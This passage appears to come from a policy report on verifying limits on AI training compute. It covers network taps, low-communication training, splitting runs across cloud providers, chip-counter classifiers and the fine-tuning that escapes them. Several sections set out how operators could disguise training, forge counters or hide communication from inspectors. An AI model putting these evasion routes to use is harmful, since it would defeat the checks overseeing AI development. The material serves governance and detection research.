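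Even a sample of 0.01 percent of the traffic would contain a lot of evidence, because over a run of a million steps it amounts to about 100 steps' worth of gradient data. A single gradient is distinctive enough to compare with the declared run, and the operator cannot predict which link the switch will sample.

These costs cover only the equipment. The inspector also needs guards, cameras or sensors to make sure nobody lays a cable that bypasses the taps.

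### Traffic that taps would miss

Many chips in the same rack are connected by copper cables, which a passive optical tap cannot copy traffic from because they do not carry light. The inspector would instead need special electronics in the network switches or in the devices that boost the signal. Cankaya expects that this would be expensive and that manufacturing could not start for at least a year. The companies that make these parts would also have to cooperate.

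The Marin run shows how much training a single rack of copper-connected chips can do. According to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the project planned to do about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months on 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks. Copper cables connect the 72 chips in each rack. At the same speed, one rack would pass MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year without sending a gradient to another rack. Nvidia also plans a system that connects 576 chips with copper, and Cankaya thinks one of these could train a model as advanced as the leading models of early 2026.

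The gap in monitoring is larger with Google's chips. Google connects more than 9,000 of them in a single pod, using optical links that have little light to spare for a tap. If the taps are only on the connections between pods, a developer could complete a frontier training run within one pod without sending any traffic through a tap. Nine thousand of Google's TPUv7 chips are equivalent to about 20,700 H100s. In 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, they could do 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over six times the European threshold.

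For these systems, the inspector would have to rely on taps at the edge of the building and on the storage network. Cankaya argues that these taps would still provide most of the protection, because even a secret job has to receive instructions and deliver results. An operator could try to hide both in data that nobody can recalculate, such as temperature readings. By the study's rough estimate, strict rules on message formats and timing could reduce hidden communication to about 100 bits per second. At that rate, it would take 5,000 years to send out the weights of a trillion-weight model, which take up 2 TB.

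But an operator wouldn't have to send the weights out over the network. Staff could carry them out on a drive if guards failed to stop them, or use the secret model inside the building and send out only short answers. The figure of 100 bits per second is also a guess, because Cankaya had no data on what real outside traffic contains. The study calls hidden communication the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge alone would be enough.

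Encryption is less of an obstacle for now, because a tap can hash encrypted traffic and the operator usually has the keys and can provide them when the inspector asks for the content. The operator can't do this if the keys are held in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that hides them even from the machine's owner. Nvidia is extending this protection to the links between its chips, though most other makers of AI chips do not encrypt theirs. If the protection became common on these links, the tap would record hashes of traffic that neither the operator nor the inspector could decrypt.

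Nobody had tested the whole system in a working pilot when Cankaya last updated the study. The cost estimates come from price lists and assumptions about traffic, and it is uncertain whether many existing optical links would keep working reliably with a tap attached. Installing one optical switch for every 256 H100s would also take about 78,000 switches to cover the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. Taps at the edge need far fewer parts, so Cankaya suggests installing them first and starting with a small pilot at a site that only does inference.

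### Training across several sites

If a training run is spread over several sites, its gradients have to leave the building, where network taps are cheapest to install. Developers have legitimate reasons to split a run this way. For example, a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt run across many sites, which would need about 3.7 million chips and could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

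Ordinary training can run across distant data centers if the connection is fast enough. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers about 1,000 km apart, using about 3,000 chips in total. The chips ran at more than 96 percent of the speed they reached in a single data center. By the same arithmetic as before, each site would exchange about 1.4 TB at every step. That much traffic needs dedicated fiber, and an inspector watching the cables would almost certainly notice it.

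### Training with less communication

Newer training methods need far less traffic between sites. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare their weights with those from the last exchange and calculate the average change:

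Δ = average over all sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

They use Δ like a gradient to update the shared weights, then start the next round. With H set to 100, they need one exchange for every 100 that ordinary training needs.

Two later versions make the traffic harder to recognize. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments, exchanges them at different times and uses 4 bits for each number. Decoupled DiLoCo also lets each site continue without waiting for the others, while a central program merges the updates as they arrive. In tests reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google's researchers divided each model into 24 fragments and exchanged each fragment every 24 steps, so one fragment crossed the link at every step. This replaces the large periodic burst with a smaller, steadier flow. The method needed about 100 times less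 bandwidth than ordinary training, and models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well.

For the trillion-weight model, exchanging 4-bit updates every 100 steps would reduce the traffic 400-fold, to an average of 10 Gb/s per site. This is below both the 25 Gb/s limit in MIRI's draft and the 30 Gb/s or so that a site with 10,000 H100s would produce by serving users at full capacity, so the volume alone would not reveal the training. The direction of the traffic might reveal it, because about half of the training traffic, or 5 Gb/s, would be incoming, whereas users' typed questions to a site that size come to only about 0.6 Gb/s. But users uploading images or other files could also explain the extra incoming traffic.

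It is not yet clear how much smaller the updates can get. In Reddy's simulations, a model with 22,000 weights needed about 5 bits per number. One bit was enough for the early training of a language model with 70 million weights, but that model was still far from fully trained.

Experiments on real networks are also much smaller than frontier training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a model with 12 billion weights was trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, with 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training. The largest published run based on DiLoCo that Rahman knew of in May 2026 was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion weights and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its participants trained it over the internet and compressed their updates 146-fold with little loss of quality. The run used about half the compute at which MIRI's draft would prohibit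 training, and roughly a thousandth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

A simulation by Rahman, who works at MIRI, suggests that a determined developer could use these methods to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold with clusters too small to require registration, although the cost rises sharply at the highest thresholds. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain.

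If the simulation is right, monitoring internet traffic would be a weak defense. Most traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider sees only how much data moves and where it goes. Each small cluster could use less bandwidth than an ordinary American household has, and could exchange its updates at irregular times without slowing the training. To stop this, a bandwidth cap would have to apply to everyone's internet connection. Rahman puts more trust in chip registries, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, because spreading a run over many sites takes more chips and staff. Rahman also recommends that MIRI's draft limit the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed, which would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

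### Splitting a run across cloud providers

A developer that rents chips can also split a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to dividing a large bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a report. They argue that cloud providers could detect such splitting with information most of them already collect.

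Seferis and Fist's method begins with individual jobs. The provider records each job's total computation, computing speed and bandwidth between machines. If any of these exceeds its threshold, the provider flags the job as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10²⁴ FLOP to catch parts of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The providers then pool their records and add up the computation in each customer's flagged jobs. They combine jobs that ran one after another, since a developer could pass partly trained weights from one to the next, and jobs that ran at the same time if these exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total is too high, someone inspects the customer.

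Seferis and Fist claim that disguises would not defeat this check, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot reduce the computation it needs. They also expect low-communication training to remain visible, because even with 1,000 times less traffic than usual, a large run would exchange a great deal of data, and a training job normally sends nothing to the outside. The only failure they identify is training that exchanges almost no data, such as training parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them at the end. They doubt that this would work for frontier-scale models.

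The argument has not been tested on real cloud records, and progress in compression has weakened part of it. Ordinary training of the trillion-weight model would exchange 4 million TB per copy over 90 days. If the providers set the alarm at a thousandth of that, or 4,000 TB, the run with 4-bit updates every 100 steps would trigger it by exchanging 10,000 TB. If the developer could instead compress the updates 146-fold, as Covenant-72B's participants did, the total would fall to about 270 TB, or 3 TB a day. A threshold low enough to catch that would probably flag many customers who were only moving files between clouds.

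The providers would still have better evidence than an internet company, because they also know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. They could investigate any customer whose flagged jobs together use enough computing for a forbidden run, even if they see no data moving between those jobs. This would cause more false alarms, which Seferis and Fist consider acceptable because few companies can afford training on this scale.

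The method also depends on knowing who the customer is. A developer that rented chips through several front companies would escape the check unless the providers discovered that the companies were linked. Seferis and Fist assume that providers verify their customers' identities, that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that all of them share their records, even across rival countries. The method does not cover a developer that trains on its own chips. If a state controls the data centers, it would supply the records used to check its own compliance, so the inspector would need independent network taps.

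## What logs kept on the chip show

An inspector has to bring in power meters and network taps, but AI chips have built-in counters that measure their own activity. On Nvidia's chips, software can read these counters through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), a standard tool. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine that every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation has. They cover how much of the time the chip and its memory are busy, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and the rest of its server. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

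The counters record the physical effects of the work, not its content. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce very similar readings whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Memory use gives a hint of the model's size, since a chip with 60 GB of memory in use holds at most 30 billion 16-bit weights. Faster physical measurements can reveal more. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. One reading a second is too slow to follow a model layer by layer.

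A log of all nine counters, read once per second at four bytes per reading, would take up about 28 TB for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, which fits on a few hard drives. It would show when each chip was working, to the second. If the inspector knows the chip's location, it would also show where the work was done.

The log is less useful for estimating the size of a job. NVML's "utilization" counter measures only the share of time in which the chip was running anything, so it can read 100 percent while the chip achieves a fifth of its peak speed. An inspector who adds up the hours of suspected training therefore gets only an upper limit on the FLOP, as with a chip count.

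### Recognizing training from nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the counters are enough to tell training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 chip-hours, on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a Blackwell data-center chip.

| Kind of work | Runs | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers and language models with up to 70 billion weights |
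| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Language models with up to 671 billion weights, image and speech models |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle chips |

They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 features, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then labeled each window as training or not. They kept all windows from one run together when splitting the data, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had learned from.

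Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. But if the errors were spread evenly, a chip that did no training would still trigger about 88 false flags a day, and the total would grow with the number of chips. An inspector can reduce false flags by requiring a higher probability before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

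The classifier also worked on chip models that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, and whichever one they left out, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work. Training on a single chip model was much less reliable, and a classifier trained only on a gaming card often did worse than random guessing on data-center chips. They tested no chips from AMD, Google or Huawei. An inspector in China would need training examples from Huawei's chips, which may have different counters.

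A snapshot is not enough to tell training from inference, so patterns over time matter. One common measure of a job is how many operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Rahman and Tajdari calculated this ratio for 286 inference setups on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training.

### Results on disguised training

An operator who wanted to break an agreement would try to make training look like something else. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tested a classifier against disguised training over five rounds. In each round, they designed new disguises to fool the current classifier, then trained the classifier on them. In the fifth round, they used knowledge of the classifier's inner workings to design the disguises.

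The classifier always detected disguises it had seen examples of in training. The harder test was whether it could detect a family of disguises when all examples of that family were withheld from training.

| Disguise withheld from the classifier | Detection |
|---|---|
| Four families on servers with several chips | 99.6–100% |
| 14 families on single chips | 94% on average, 59% for the worst |
| Full fine-tuning, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 87% |
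| Light fine-tuning, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43% |

Light fine-tuning here means low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones.

These rates are for an inspector who has already seen many other disguises. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed one single-chip family of disguises completely and caught 6 percent of another. Against the disguises designed with inside knowledge, the classifier from the previous round caught as little as 6 percent. The figures of 43 and 87 percent were measured after it had trained on other attacks of the same kind, which a real inspector would first have to discover.

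For a cap on large training runs, the results from multi-chip servers matter most. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 would take about 80 years to reach MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a server with eight would take about ten. A run of that size therefore has to use many chips, and Rahman and Tajdari found that exchanging data between chips leaves additional marks in each chip's counters. The single-chip gaps are more worrying under a ban on all training or a low cap on fine-tuning.

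The multi-chip tests used servers with at most eight chips, whereas a large run connects thousands across many servers. Rahman and Tajdari expect such runs to stay recognizable because they need so much communication, but did not test any. All four multi-chip families come from the round before disguises could be designed with knowledge of the classifier. Every disguise also used standard AI software, so nobody knows how well the classifier would work if an operator rewrote the low-level programs that control the chip.

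### What the energy argument proves

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect training to stay detectable. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference because of the backward pass, and they conclude that it also uses three times as much energy per token. An operator can spread this energy use over time or train less, but cannot update the weights without it.

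An inspector can use total energy to distinguish training from inference only if they know how many tokens the chips processed. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, processing a billion tokens takes 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in inference and 2.4 × 10²¹ in training. On the earlier assumptions for H100 servers, that is about 600 kWh for inference and 1,800 kWh for training. But inference on three billion tokens also uses 1,800 kWh, and none of the nine counters records the number of tokens. Monitoring traffic between the building and the outside could give a rough count of the tokens that users received, but an operator could attribute the remaining energy use to staff using the model inside the building.

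The factor of three is also a ratio of computation, not energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that on the A100 they measured, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by much more than a factor of three. Training in an efficient format could therefore use less energy per token than inference in an inefficient one. Inference also wastes energy because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and draws power while it waits.

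High energy use does not prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five workloads that did not train a model but whose power draw rose and fell as it does in training. One of them computed each weight update and then discarded it. The researchers' detection rules labeled each workload as training in at least 97 percent of traces.

Training requires a minimum amount of energy, so a chip that used very little cannot have done much training, just as with a whole facility. Energy is also useful in combination with other readings. Rahman and Tajdari added cumulative energy and the relation between power and memory use to their classifier in the third round, and they credit these features with helping to catch the hardest single-chip disguises.

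### Whether the operator can falsify the counters

All of these results assume that the numbers are genuine. That is reasonable when the suspect is a cloud company's customer, because the customer controls only the programs that run on the rented chips, and the company can read the counters itself. Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as the missing part of Seferis and Fist's scheme for catching customers who split a run among several providers, since that scheme requires each provider to recognize training on its own machines.

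The assumption fails when the operator owns the chips. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even the H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. To prevent this, the inspector needs a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to the chip that lets an outsider trust what it reports. Rahman and Tajdari list three things such a mechanism must provide.

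| Requirement | What the operator could do without it | What the H100 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reading of the counters | Report invented values | No protection for this purpose |
| Signed messages to the inspector | Replace the log, or replay an old one from permitted work | A secret key for signing reports on the chip's identity and state |
| Verified monitoring software | Install a monitor that labels everything as inference | Signature checks on Nvidia's own firmware at startup |

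The H100's existing protections are part of confidential computing, a feature Nvidia designed so that customers could process private data on someone else's machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works. Nvidia burns a unique key into each chip during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can use it. A second key, derived from the chip's built-in identity, signs a report that the chip is genuine and in a trustworthy state. The report does not cover how the chip has been used. An inspector could use the same machinery to get a signed log of the counters, with a fresh random number in each request so that the operator could not resend an old log. Someone would first have to protect the path from the counters to the signature.

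Methods for verifying software are more developed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system that uses keys in the server's main processor and in the AI chip to sign a record of the software loaded at the start and any code or data loaded later. The record is difficult to fake, but the system cannot stop an operator from running something else.

Rival states would find these protections harder to trust than a company's customers do. Much of Nvidia's security software is secret, and Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of its design by intercepting messages between components. They tested only one of their server's eight H100s because its version of confidential computing did not support several chips at once. The design is also not intended to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections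 inside, and a state that owns the chips can open as many as it likes. Monfared and colleagues cite research that broke such protections in practice at low cost.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that limited security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For agreements between states, the paper suggests adding seals that reveal tampering, independent sensors, and intelligence agencies watching for evasion.

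An ordinary power meter is one such sensor. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its readings with the chip's own power counter during 49 jobs. For the ordinary jobs, the plug's reading rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt on the counter. Several disguises also made the computer's main processor work hard, which the chip's counters did not register. The plug showed the computer using 180 to 230 watts beyond the chip's own power, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary computing jobs. A meter would therefore catch an operator who grossly understated the chip's power, but it cannot check the memory or clock readings.

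Better hardware will take years. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to three years to put a secure processor next to existing chips, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated two to five years to build the protection into new chips and replace enough of the old ones. Both sides would have to be confident that the other had not planted a weakness in the design, which has few precedents. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification* notes that chipmakers also have little reason to start, because nothing obliges them to build any of it.

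### Tests that need less trust, and counters that cost more

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that an inspector could still use if the operator had tampered with both the server and the chip. The inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. Three of their four tests make the chip calculate, which takes longer if it is busy with another job. On an H100, a matrix-multiplication puzzle took longer while a language model was running, and larger models caused longer delays.

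The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The inspector fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB with random data, then sends questions that the chip can answer only by reading that data. The questions come at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. In one trial, loading a language model with 72 billion weights forced part of the data out of the chip's memory, and the delay was obvious.

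This test barely affects the chip's speed or power use, but it takes up three quarters of its memory. The remaining 20 GB can hold at most 10 billion weights in 16-bit form, so the test suits chips that an operator declares idle much better than chips that serve a large model. None of the four tests identifies the type of work, since training and inference both occupy a chip. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm threshold and report no error rates. Their method can recognize a chip's model from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but it cannot tell two chips of the same model apart. An operator could therefore substitute an identical chip for the one under inspection.

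*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses much more detailed counters to check whether a model is as large as its operator claims. It reads them through Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for finding out why code is slow. The counters record the operations and memory traffic of each small program the chip runs, which depend on the model's dimensions. The published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) tests whether the method accepts a claimed minimum size of 75 percent of the model's real size and rejects one of 125 percent.

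Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE identifies kinds of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. That is too slow for continuous use, though an inspector might use WAVE for an occasional spot check. WAVE also reveals more about the model's design than the nine simple counters do.

| Method | What it can show | Cost to the operator | What the inspector must trust |
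|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Whether a chip is training | No measurable slowdown | The chip's counters |
| Monfared and colleagues, memory test | Whether most of a chip's memory is free | 60 GB of the chip's memory | The timing of its answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether a model matches its claimed size | Jobs take 13 to 54 times as long | The chip's counters |

### The dispute over using classifiers between states

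Scher and Thiergart doubt that such classifiers would hold up between rival states, even with genuine readings. An inspector would normally have to develop the classifier at home, and the other state might use different chips, software and model designs. That state could also run any code to make training resemble inference. They guess this would raise the cost of training by about 20 percent. In a more pessimistic example, training runs at 40 percent of a chip's peak speed and inference at 20 percent. An operator who slowed training to match would need twice as long or twice as many chips, and Scher and Thiergart think a state might accept that.

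In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, their classifier worked well on unfamiliar Nvidia chips and against most unfamiliar disguises. They conclude that the inspector has the advantage, especially on servers with several chips. They treat an operator knowing the classifier's inner workings as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

The forum post replies that this would be the normal situation under a treaty. Two states that distrust each other would both insist on examining the detector before agreeing to it, so neither would need to steal anything. On this view, the detection rates to plan for are 43 and 87 percent, not 98. The objection seems right for a treaty, because a state is unlikely to accept accusations based on a detector it isn't allowed to inspect. A domestic regulator can keep its detector secret and update it without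 notice.

The post suggests publishing the detector and keeping only the timing of the measurements secret and random. This would make it harder to arrange training around the checks, but it would not help much against a disguise that works all the time.

The extra computing needed to evade a limit matters more when the limit is higher. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 325 H100s for 90 days. A 20 percent penalty raises that to 390 chips, and a 100 percent penalty raises it to 650. The 325 extra chips in the second case would cost about $8 million at $25,000 each, which would not deter a state. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same doubling requires another 32,500 H100s, worth more than $800 million. Rahman and Tajdari's claim that evasion is uneconomic is more convincing at that scale, where the extra chips would also be harder to hide.

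As a remedy, Scher and Thiergart propose making reference recordings of permitted work, a method Kimpson tested with a current probe. Inspectors would need to see the code while they record, and might also have to live on site with limited contact with home so that they could not pass on secrets. Kimpson's results support training a classifier on the monitored chip's own workloads. Such a classifier caught all of the most difficult disguised run, while one trained on separate recordings of other workloads on the same chip caught 0.6 percent.

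Any such classifier also works only if training and inference continue to look different. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to separate as developers rely more on fine-tuning and on heavy computation during inference.

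## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other training that resembles ordinary use

Classifiers can recognize training because it includes steps that inference lacks: a backward pass, a weight update and, when several chips share a job, an exchange of gradients. But in much of the work that now improves AI models, those steps are small, or happen later or on other chips.

| Work | Procedure | What an inspector might notice | What looks like ordinary inference |
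|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | Train a small set of added weights | Weight updates on a few chips for a few hours | Facility power and outside traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | Let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, adjust the weights | Weight updates on some chips, new weights arriving at others | The chips that write the attempts |
| Distillation | Train one model on another's outputs | A small training run | The chips that run the other model |
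| Generating training data | Save a model's outputs for later training | Less traffic to users, no daily cycle | Everything measured on the chips |

### A fine-tuning run that takes an afternoon

Take a model with 70 billion weights and 100 million tokens of new text, enough for about 10,000 research papers. By the 6ND rule, fine-tuning the model on this text takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

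Eight H100s at 40 percent utilization do this in 3.7 hours. At 8.4 kW, they use 31 kWh, about as much as an American household uses in a day.

That estimate is for adjusting every weight. Common methods of doing this need around 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.1 TB for this model, but eight H100s have only 640 GB. The operator would have to add chips or move some of the data into the server's main memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this problem by keeping the original weights fixed, which take up only 140 GB, and training a small set of added weights called an adapter. LoRA also skips part of the backward pass, so it needs about 4 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6, which shortens the run to two and a half hours.

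The next table compares the full run of 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with legal thresholds and the amounts of computing that outside evidence can miss.

| Point of comparison | Compute | Number of such fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, prior approval | 10²² FLOP | 240 |
| 16 H100s for 90 days, the largest cluster MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored | 4.9 × 10²² FLOP | 1,200 |
| MIRI draft, prohibition on post-training | 10²³ FLOP | 2,400 |
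| European threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 240,000 |
| Hidden work that an energy total could miss at a site with 100,000 H100s | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 million |

No one could identify this run from a chip count or an electricity bill, because even the 16 H100s in Parshall's smallest cluster would finish it in under two hours.

Only measurements at the chip have a chance of detecting LoRA fine-tuning, and they are weakest on this kind of training. LoRA accounted for just 42 of the 867 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari recorded, so their high overall accuracy is little evidence of how well LoRA can be detected. When LoRA runs were disguised, detection fell to 43 percent.

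Training an adapter also leaves less network evidence than training the full model. An adapter with 200 million weights takes up 0.4 GB in 16-bit numbers, so chips that train it together exchange 350 times less data per step than they would for all 70 billion weights. The finished adapter is also easy to move. Even at 100 bits per second, Cankaya's rough estimate for hidden communication under strict rules, the operator could send it out in a year, or in three months if it were compressed to 4 bits per weight.

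### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as a math problem or a piece of software. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. The chips do the same calculations to write rollouts as they would to answer a customer.

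How much of the work is inference depends on whether one counts operations or time. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it about 6, so if the developer uses every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. It takes a much larger share of the chips' time, because waiting for memory slows text generation. If generation runs at 5 percent of peak speed and the weight updates at 40 percent, the time per token is proportional to

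generation: 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40

update: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

Generation then takes 40 ÷ 55, or 73 percent, of the chip-hours. The share rises to 84 percent if the developer throws away half the attempts. These utilization figures are assumptions, but the result is close to the 80 percent of running time that the documentation for OpenRLHF, a widely used open-source program for this kind of training, gives. An inspector who counted only chip-hours that a classifier labels as training would miss most of the job.

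Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text (pretraining). When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had scaled reinforcement learning up to the level of pretraining. If the two stages each used half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the model, reinforcement learning used 2.5 × 10²⁶, which is 25 times the European threshold. DeepSeek, which has far fewer chips, reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining.

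An operator could not easily hide a run as large as Grok 4's. If three quarters of its FLOP went into weight updates, those updates alone would occupy about 61,000 H100s for 90 days and would resemble ordinary training. An inspector would notice the run but underestimate its size.

Smaller reinforcement learning runs are harder to find because the developer can use one group of chips to generate the model's attempts at tasks and another to update its weights. A billion tokens of attempts take up only about 4 GB. In 90 days, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could train a model with 70 billion weights on 117 billion tokens of attempts. A declared data center could generate those attempts while appearing to serve customers.

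The chips that generate text in reinforcement learning leave one trace, the repeated arrival of new weights. A server that answers customers can keep the same model for weeks, but one used in reinforcement learning needs new weights every round or every few rounds. For the 70-billion-weight model, each delivery is 140 GB per copy, which a tap on the storage network or between the chips could record. If the developer trains only an adapter, each delivery is only 0.4 GB.

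Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the growth of inference will affect governance very differently depending on whether it mainly serves outside users or is part of a developer's internal training program. Measurements from the chips are much the same in both cases.

### Distillation and generated data

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a version in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher grades every token, which gives the student much more information than a single score for the whole answer.

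In distillation, the teacher model can do nearly all the computing. Generating a billion tokens with a teacher of 405 billion weights takes 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP of inference. Training a student of 8 billion weights on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 6 percent of the total. The student's run has the usual signs of training, but it is as small as the fine-tuning run above. The teacher's chips show none of these signs, and they may belong to another company, which sees only a customer sending many queries.

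A developer can also generate training data now and decide later which model to train on it. A model with 70 billion weights needs 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, which would take 1,000 H100s about 33 days at 5 percent utilization. The saved text would average 1.4 megabytes a second and fit on a 4 TB drive. An inspector might wonder why so little text leaves the building and why the load does not fall at night, but a company translating an archive or testing its own software would produce the same readings.

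An output's purpose can change after the chips have produced it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Its invented example gives 64 percent to research that improves capabilities and 19 percent to serving customers. A separate 2 percent is for answers that were produced to serve customers but that the company later trains on, either directly or after paraphrasing them.

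Dean and Larsen therefore rely on the company's records. Each inference entry would record the user, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. An outside auditor would check the published totals. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would be unreliable if the company were under pressure to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's in December 2025, 6 percent is 104,000 H100-equivalents, which could do 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That accuracy might be enough to show that a company had moved half its chips from research to customers, but it would not rule out a large secret run.

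### What small runs have achieved

Published results from 2025 suggest that runs this small can improve a model a lot, so an agreement may not be able to ignore them. The table gives scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, before and after each kind of training. The costs assume $2 per chip-hour and exclude training the original models.

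| Training | Score before and after | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers | 27% → 50% | 7 | $14 |
| Qwen3-8B, distillation with the teacher grading each token | 55% → 74% | 1,800 | $3,600 |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 55% → 68% | 17,920 | $36,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 16% → over 70% | 101,000 | $203,000 |

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained s1, a model with 32 billion weights, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The worked answers they trained it on came from a Google model, so this too was distillation. Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of improving the same 8-billion-weight model and found that distillation gave better results with about a tenth of the computing, though it requires a strong teacher. DeepSeek's run used 512 chips for about eight days and would have taken nearly nine months on 16 chips. A cap on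 the size of unmonitored clusters would therefore have seriously hindered DeepSeek's method but hardly affected the other two developers. Models in late 2026 do far better on such tests, but the gains from these runs show how much a little extra training can change a model.

Some of this training brings out skills that the model already has. One way to check is to let the original model try each problem many times. If it succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

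1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the trained versions. The training had made success more reliable without widening the range of problems the models could solve. Muennighoff and colleagues offer a similar explanation for s1, which was trained on 1,000 examples, too few to teach much mathematics.

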